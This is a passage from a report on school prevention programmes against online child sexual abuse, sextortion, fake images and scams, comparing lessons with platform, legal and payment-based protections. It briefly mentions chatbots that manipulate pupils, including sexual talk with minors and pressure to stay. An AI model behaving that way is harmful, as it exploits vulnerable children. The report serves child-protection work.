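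The gains shrink without reminders. Seven studies of skills reported longer follow-ups, with an average effect of 0.32 that was about 0.16 lower for each additional month. This rate is unreliable because it comes from comparing different programmes, but knowledge also declined after the Spanish grooming lesson. Both reviews of abuse lessons recommend repetition on this basis, although neither compared programmes with and without booster sessions. The most direct support comes from research on misinformation, in which boosters aimed at memory helped. In a good booster, pupils recall the advice and apply it to a new example instead of seeing the old slides again.

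WHO recommends adding online material to already tested programmes on bullying, dating violence and healthy relationships. In one large review, about a quarter of the cyberbullying programmes had only some online content, and these also reduced cyberbullying. According to the Youth Endowment Fund, dating violence prevention reduces violence by 17% on average. It is not known whether these benefits would extend to grooming by adults, but learning to recognise controlling behaviour in a boyfriend should make it easier for pupils to recognise it in a stranger.

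### How programmes go wrong

**A single assembly** may teach pupils little. In the meta-analysis, one-session programmes had an effect on knowledge of 0.29, compared with 0.76 for weekly ones, and the single-session estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. A teacher can spot the problem a month later if pupils remember the speaker's story but can't say whom they would tell.

**Fear.** Experts long advised against frightening young people, but WHO notes that newer reviews found some fear messages change behaviour. There is little guidance on using them with children. The Cochrane review found no sign that abuse-prevention lessons frighten pupils on average, but a few pupils could still be badly upset. Lu and colleagues describe a study in which pupils who received extra help with language applied the warnings too broadly and became distressed. A child might, for example, start to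 treat every hug as dangerous.

Threats of prosecution can also backfire. WHO warns that pupils who know many classmates have sent nudes without being prosecuted may stop believing the teacher. WHO also found that telling pupils what other people think is right tends to work better than telling them how common a behaviour is.

**Blame.** One Malaysian programme in WHO's sample asked pupils whether they wanted "sleazy teen photos" to surface when they were looking for a job. A girl whose picture is already circulating may conclude that the teacher would think her sleazy. Programmes that taught children that abuse is never their fault produced larger gains in knowledge, though some of the tests asked about exactly that. Small changes of wording may help:

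| Common wording | What a victim may conclude | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| "Never send nudes." | "I caused this." | "If someone has a picture of you, we'll help, however they got it." |
| "Once it's online, it's there forever." | "Nobody can help me." | "Some services can block copies, even before anyone posts the picture." |
| "Don't be fooled." | "I was stupid." | "These people practise, and they fool clever people too." |

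No trial seems to have compared these wordings. The second row also involves a conflict, because warning that a picture lasts forever may deter a boy from making a fake. A teacher who gives this warning should mention the removal services straight afterwards.

A lesson can make people more confident without making them safer, as Google's course and the Nigerian fraud training may have done. Schools can check for this by having pupils judge ten short conversations before and after the lesson, and asking each time how many they think they got right. If the average score rises from six to seven while pupils' average estimate rises from six to nine, the lesson has made them overconfident.

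**Dated or impossible rules.** WHO notes that many programmes predate good research on how online abuse happens. A rule against talking to strangers would stop a child from contacting a helpline. A ban on meeting online friends conflicts with some pupils' experience. In surveys covering 19 countries, 16% of those aged 9 to 16 had met in person, in the past year, someone they first knew online, and 70% of those who had done so were happy about it. Pupils who have had a good experience may dismiss the rest of the lesson, so it should focus on the meetings most likely to be risky, especially romantic ones.

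**No route for disclosures.** Lu and colleagues cite research in China that questioned the value of school programmes where there are few services for children who disclose abuse. At the rate in the Cochrane trials, there would be about three disclosures in a year group of 200, so the school needs a trained person, a private room and a referral route before the first lesson, as it does for fake images. A pupil who starts to disclose in front of the class needs a kind response and a private conversation soon afterwards, so that classmates don't hear more than the pupil meant to tell them.

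### Whom the lessons miss

School programmes miss children who are not in school, who make up 20% of primary-age children in low-income countries and 3% in rich ones, according to figures cited by Lu and colleagues. Some enrolled pupils also miss lessons because they are absent or opt out. In the four English schools that tried Think Again, a programme against dating and gender-based violence, 503 of the 734 pupils identified for the study completed the first survey. Schools should repeat lessons for pupils who missed them, since frequent absence can be a sign of trouble.

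Young people in care may need more than a lesson, since those who took the German online modules designed for them did no better than those on a waiting list. Homework should let pupils work with any adult they trust, because a task to do "with your parents" can exclude a child in foster care and endanger one whose parent is abusing them.

Pupils with disabilities may find it harder to tell whether something was abuse and to disclose it, according to research that Lu and colleagues cite. They may need simpler rules, more repetition and a separate check that they have understood. WHO cites an analysis of 70 studies that identified paying attention to high-risk groups as good practice, but warns that research often doesn't show whether results apply to sexual and gender minorities.

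An and colleagues list sexual minority pupils among those at higher risk of grooming, along with pupils born abroad and pupils whose parents have separated. LGBTQ+ teenagers also reported more sextortion in Thorn's survey. A boy who has not told his family that he is gay may fear that reporting a blackmailer will reveal it, so staff should promise not to tell anyone he is gay unless his safety requires it. Lessons should include same-sex examples without presenting them as a special danger.

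Every lesson on financial sextortion should include an example of a boy asking for help, since most of those who report it are boys. It is unclear whether boys need different teaching. The meta-analysis found larger gains in skills in groups with fewer girls, but some earlier research suggested that boys benefit less.

Lessons may also miss potential offenders. The Youth Endowment Fund reports that 55% of 13- to 17-year-olds in England and Wales had been taught about consent, but only 39% of those who admitted sexual violence said they had been taught about it. Some of the rest may have had lessons but forgotten or ignored them.

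### A plan for one school year

Think Again is a useful starting point for planning because its evaluators recorded what busy schools managed to do. It offered nine lessons of 45 to 60 minutes for pupils aged 13 and 14, three hours of training for teachers, and groups in which staff and pupils planned changes across the school. All four schools taught at least six lessons, but only two taught all nine, and only two ran the groups as intended. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the programme reduced violence. The evaluators recommended training teachers earlier, in the summer term, and updating some of the materials.

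The following plan is for 200 pupils of that age in eight classes. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

| When | What happens | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| June, before the school year | Eight teachers train for three hours and rehearse receiving a disclosure; older pupils point out dated examples | 24 hours |
| September | All classes take a 20-minute anonymous survey; pupils choose a trusted adult as homework | 3 hours |
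| October–November | Four classes, chosen by lot, have six weekly 45-minute lessons | 18 hours |
| December | All classes repeat the survey | 3 hours |
| January–February | The other four classes have the same lessons | 18 hours |
| March and June | All classes have a 20-minute booster with new examples | 5 hours |
| June | All classes take the final survey | 3 hours |

The six lessons would cover respectful and controlling relationships; requests for secrecy, pictures or money; refusing someone who persists; threats and whom to tell; fake images; and scams and chatbots. Each would include practice, and in at least one, pupils would help a fictional friend.

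The plan takes roughly 75 hours of staff time, not counting preparation or work with pupils who disclose abuse. If the lessons fit into time already set aside for relationships education, the main extra cost is the training. According to WHO, an American school programme against sexual abuse cost US$43 per pupil. At that rate, the plan would cost $8,600 for this year group, but the American programme may have differed in length. Think Again's evaluators could not collect enough data to calculate its full cost, so schools should log their own hours from the start.

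The survey should test pupils on conversations they have not seen in class, including some honest ones, and ask how many they think they got right. It should also ask whom they would tell about a threat, how willing they would be to tell that person, and how worried they feel about going online. Pupils should sit apart to answer it. Teachers should separately record which lessons they taught and what they left out.

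With only four classes in each group, the December comparison can show a large difference in knowledge or worry, but not whether fewer pupils became victims. It is mainly useful as a safety check, because if the classes that have had the lessons are more frightened or less willing to tell an adult, the school can change the lessons before the other half of the year group takes them.

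## How much education can do beside other protections

Even a school that runs its prevention programme well controls only part of what happens to its pupils. It can teach a girl to ignore messages from men she doesn't know, but the app company decides whether those men can message her. Campaigners and researchers have long debated how much responsibility for prevention should fall on girls like her.

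### Who should carry the burden

In 2006 a task force of the Catholic Medical Association, an American group, argued against classroom programmes on sexual abuse, saying that children can't stop offenders, who are stronger, more experienced and more cunning. Critics also commonly said it was unfair to expect children to try. The sociologist David Finkelhor answered them in *Prevention of Sexual Abuse Through Educational Programs Directed Toward Children* (2007). He agreed that the burden should not rest on children alone, but thought it would be wrong to withhold skills that might help them. He pointed out that motorists are responsible for not hitting cyclists, yet few people object to telling children to wear helmets.

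Finkelhor also thought the critics based their picture of offenders too much on men in prison, whose crimes were more serious and more often repeated. Other young people commit up to a third of sexual offences against children, and some adults act on impulse or worry about getting caught. Even determined offenders choose among children by how easily they can manipulate them.

An offender whom a well-taught pupil turns away may move on to a classmate who missed the lesson. If that happens, the helmet comparison is weaker, because one child's helmet puts no other cyclist in danger. A platform that stops strangers from messaging any child avoids this problem among its own users, although offenders can move to another platform.

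The debate now centres on technology companies. LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) describes a study of 108 safety and privacy changes that 70 platforms made between 2024 and 2026. Its author, Steve Wood, is a former deputy commissioner at Britain's data protection regulator. Until 2024, Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had mostly changed their default settings, for example by making teenagers' accounts private. Since then they have mostly added tools that families must operate, such as parental controls. Wood says this "shifts responsibility for online safety to the child". There is little independent evidence of how many families use these tools or whether they work.

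The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide prevention charity, calls strong regulation the "most powerful lever" against preventable harm in its *Growing up in the online world Consultation Response* (2026). Its *A roadmap for a better online future* (2026) also pairs a "polluter pays" approach to companies with a chapter on education as inoculation. Like Finkelhor, the charity wants both regulation and education, and most of the disagreement is about which should come first.

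In *This is a multidisciplinary issue* (2024), an interview with the journalist Rollo Romig, Finkelhor still calls prevention education for children and parents "the most effective tool we have". But the alternatives he criticises are sex offender registers, background checks and harsher sentences, so the interview doesn't show how education compares with safer platforms. He also thinks separate courses on online abuse are a mistake, because they crowd out broader and better-tested ones.

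Education is cheap. The 40-minute Spanish lesson on grooming, for example, needed only classroom computers. Education also covers threats that no filter can detect, such as a boyfriend who presses a girl for a picture on the way home from school. Often only the victim or a friend knows about a threat. According to WeProtect Global Alliance, about 3% of children who had been sexually abused online told a helpline or the police, while 40% told friends.

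Lessons can also put responsibility on possible offenders. Responsible Behavior with Youth and Children, a five-session American course for pupils aged 11 to 14, teaches them about consent and how to behave safely towards younger children and their peers. WeProtect Global Alliance reports that in a randomised trial with 160 pupils, those who took the course knew more and felt more able to prevent sexual harm. These results don't show that fewer of them harmed anyone. A trial in 24 German schools is under way.

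### Default settings, blocked pictures and age checks

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, reviewed more than 100 studies of measures against online child sexual abuse. *Detecting, Deterring, Investigating and Prosecuting Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026), its report on the review, concludes that education can reduce risk but can't replace holding platforms accountable. It also finds that most measures detect abuse after it has happened. WeProtect Global Alliance says it is not yet possible to rank the options by strength of evidence, so no other measure has been shown to work better than education.

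Default settings are the most appealing alternative to education because they work without any effort from the child. Some platforms make teenagers' accounts private, restrict direct messages and turn off location sharing. No controlled study seems to have tested whether these settings reduce solicitation. They depend on the platform knowing the user's age, so a ten-year-old who signed up as an adult may get none of them. Schools could ask parents to check the date of birth on their children's accounts, which takes a few minutes.

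Apple's Communication Safety, which is on by default for child accounts, blurs nude pictures and warns the child. In June 2026 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to stop children sending nude images (South China Morning Post, *UK’s Starmer gives Apple, Google 3 months*, 2026). In September the British government announced a law to prevent children from taking, sharing or viewing them (DCMS, *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws*). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids* that child safety groups support the law, while privacy experts warn about scanning.

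Blocking could help most where lessons are weakest, when someone keeps pressing a girl for a picture. If she can't bring herself to refuse, she could say that her phone won't let her. One expert interviewed by WeProtect Global Alliance finds this idea powerful. But blocking on her phone can't stop someone else from making a fake picture of her on another device.

Age checks are supposed to keep children away from risky services or give them safer settings. WeProtect Global Alliance describes three methods:

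| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The user enters a birth date | Anyone can lie |
| Software estimates age, often from a face | Studies found error rates of up to 34% to 73% among teenagers |
| The user shows official ID | It raises privacy concerns and excludes people without documents |

Australia has restricted social media for under-16s since December 2025. LifeLab, at the University of Southampton, argues that such bans are easy to get round, and describes young people who fooled face checks, shared family accounts or used a parent's ID. It also worries that companies will do less to protect children once they can assume that under-16s have left. Only 24% of the people it surveyed expected a higher age limit to make young people safer, though that measures opinion, not harm. Save the Children's *Beyond a ban* proposes a better test, which is whether fewer children are harmed and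 more can ask for help.

### Detection, payments and app bans

Platforms can find known abuse images by their digital fingerprints. Companies also warn each other about suspicious accounts and links through a programme called Lantern. WeProtect Global Alliance reports that in 2024 they acted against more than 100,000 accounts and removed more than 7,000 pieces of abuse material. These figures don't measure how many children escaped abuse, and an offender can open another account.

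Fingerprints work only for pictures somebody has already identified, so a new fake can spread until someone reports it. Encrypted apps, where many offenders take their conversations, also make abuse harder to detect. Companies therefore still rely on victims to report abuse, but in one global study of sextortion only 4% of children had reported it to the platform. A lesson that raised that share would make the company's tools more effective, provided the company responded. A 15-year-old British girl told WeProtect Global Alliance that users often don't hear back, which makes reporting feel pointless.

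IPIE calls financial systems the most underused way to fight online child sexual abuse. Most existing measures trace money after the harm, and few interrupt payments. Culture Reframed, a campaign group, quotes the review's recommendations, which include making payment and gift exchange platforms report suspicious transactions. The review also recommends that companies criminals often use for such transactions be required to disrupt flagged payments. A bank might, for example, hold a 15-year-old's first transfer to a stranger overnight to give him time to tell someone.

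There is little research on whether payment controls reduce financial sextortion, so the case for them rests on how the crime works. They also would not help victims whose blackmailers want more pictures or a meeting instead of money.

There seems to be no study of whether banning apps that make fake sexual images reduces the number of victims. A ban can't remove every such app, and people determined to make these images would probably keep looking for one. But it could make the apps harder to find, which may stop some pupils, since many children who share other children's sexual images do so out of boredom or as a joke, according to WeProtect Global Alliance.

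### Police and warnings to offenders

Australian reports of financial sextortion of children rose by nearly 60% between December 2022 and the start of the 2023 school year. WeProtect Global Alliance reports that they have fallen since January 2024, and that the police-led centre that collects them credits police work, prevention messages and education together. Nobody can tell how much each contributed, or whether reports fell because victims came forward less often. Police also struggle to reach offenders abroad, and many financial sextortion offenders are in countries such as Nigeria, the Philippines and Côte d'Ivoire.

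The evidence for tougher treatment of known offenders is also weak. In *The prevention of childhood sexual abuse* (2009), Finkelhor found little evidence that registers, employment checks or longer sentences prevent abuse. He found better evidence for counselling offenders, particularly young ones, to stop them reoffending. This matters to schools because some offenders are pupils.

Regulation is another way to protect young people. Ofcom, which enforces Britain's Online Safety Act, has opened investigations into companies responsible for more than 90 services, according to the UK government's *Growing up in the online world*. LSE reports that enforcement is intensifying in Britain and the EU, but sees no evidence yet that it is changing companies' broader strategies.

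Warnings to offenders have some of the better evidence. The Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, worked with the IWF and Pornhub's owner to test a warning message and chatbot on Pornhub's British site. When someone searched for sexual images of children, the chatbot pointed them to confidential help. WeProtect Global Alliance reports that such searches fell significantly over 18 months and rose again when the researchers switched the chatbot off for a month. The rise makes it less likely that the fall would have happened anyway.

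The warnings appeared 2.8 million times, but only 1,656 people asked for information about the helpline, or about one for every 1,700 warnings. Some users may have searched elsewhere. The study measured searches for images, so it doesn't show whether warnings would stop adults from messaging children.

### Warning a young person during a conversation

Young people may have forgotten a lesson from October when a scammer writes in May. Software could instead warn them during the conversation. In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) trained a language model on about 900 scam conversations, mostly invented. As a user chats with a stranger, the model writes what a scammer would probably say next and shows it only to the user, with a score for how suspicious the chat looks. The user has reason to worry if the stranger's next message closely matches the prediction, whereas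 in an honest chat the predictions look out of place.

The tool Tan and colleagues tested made people better at recognising scams, especially fake job offers, but those most at risk were often the least willing to accept help from AI. Schools face the same difficulty with pupils who are attached to an online friend. The study did not test the tool on grooming. A version for children would have to read their private messages and show them what an abuser might write next.

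A simple warning would avoid the first of those problems. The closest evidence is the Japanese trial of warnings to high-risk players, which had promising results among female users. Lessons could teach pupils to show the conversation to someone they trust when such a warning appears.

### What happens to 1,000 pupils

WeProtect Global Alliance compares protections to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, and a child is harmed when the holes line up.

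Suppose that adults sexually solicit 150 of 1,000 pupils, and that 70 of the 150 respond sexually. A lesson that cuts responses by a fifth would reduce the number who respond to 56. A platform change that halves solicitation would reduce it to 35, and both together would reduce it to 28. If AI allows offenders to solicit twice as many pupils and neither measure is in place, 140 would respond.

| Situation | Pupils solicited | Respond without the lesson | Respond with the lesson |
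|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 150 | 70 | 56 |
| Platform change halves solicitation | 75 | 35 | 28 |
| AI doubles solicitation | 300 | 140 | 112 |
| AI doubles it and the platform change halves it | 150 | 70 | 56 |

If solicitation doubled, the lesson would have to halve responses just to keep them at 70. It would still be worth teaching, because it would prevent 28 responses instead of 14. A growing threat therefore makes the lesson more valuable, even while more pupils come to harm. The platform change also keeps 75 pupils from receiving a request at all, which a lesson cannot do.

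Only the starting shares come from survey data, which Calvete and colleagues collected in the Spanish trial. The sizes of the three effects are invented. The trial did not show a significant overall fall in responses, so assuming a fall of a fifth may be too optimistic. Nobody has shown that a platform change halves solicitation.

The example also assumes that everyone who responded had first received a request, that only the pupils who respond are harmed, and that offenders don't move to another app or school. It treats every response as equally serious, although one pupil may send a single message and another may meet the adult.

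The combined results would change if AI made requests more persuasive as well as more common, as the week-long experiment on romance scams suggests it may. If 60% of the 300 solicited pupils responded instead of 47%, the lesson would have to prevent 61% of the 180 responses to get back to 70. A platform may also block mainly the clumsiest approaches, in which case halving solicitation would prevent fewer than half of the responses.

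The lesson and the platform change may also miss the same children. A boy who gave a false age online may also often miss school. In the worst case, the lesson helps only pupils whom the platform already protects, and the two together leave 35 responses, the same number as the platform change alone. That is another reason to repeat lessons for absent pupils and to help the families least likely to check their children's settings.

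### Which protection suits which threat

WeProtect Global Alliance's *Preventable, not inevitable* sorts prevention into children's participation, community education and support, digital safety, and law. Each has a role in preventing abuse, interrupting it and helping victims afterwards. The table applies this framework to the threats in this report and adds fraud and chatbots, which the framework does not cover. It is a judgement about where each protection can help most, because few of these measures are backed by good evidence.

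| Threat | Lessons and parents | Platforms and devices | Law, police and payment companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming | Help a child notice demands for secrecy and tell someone, including when the adult is a person she knows | Stop unknown adults from messaging children | Investigate offenders and treat young ones |
| Sextortion | Get the victim to tell someone early and not pay | Block nude pictures before they are sent, and remove copies | Interrupt payments and pursue groups across borders |
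| Fake sexual images | Discourage pupils from making or forwarding them | Remove copies quickly | Restrict the apps and require removal |
| Romance scams and other fraud | Build the habit of stopping and checking with someone | Close fake accounts and warn users during a chat | Delay or block suspicious payments |
| Manipulation by chatbots | Help a pupil notice what the attachment leads her to do | Remove sexual talk with minors and pressure to stay | Require safety tests before release, as LSE recommends |
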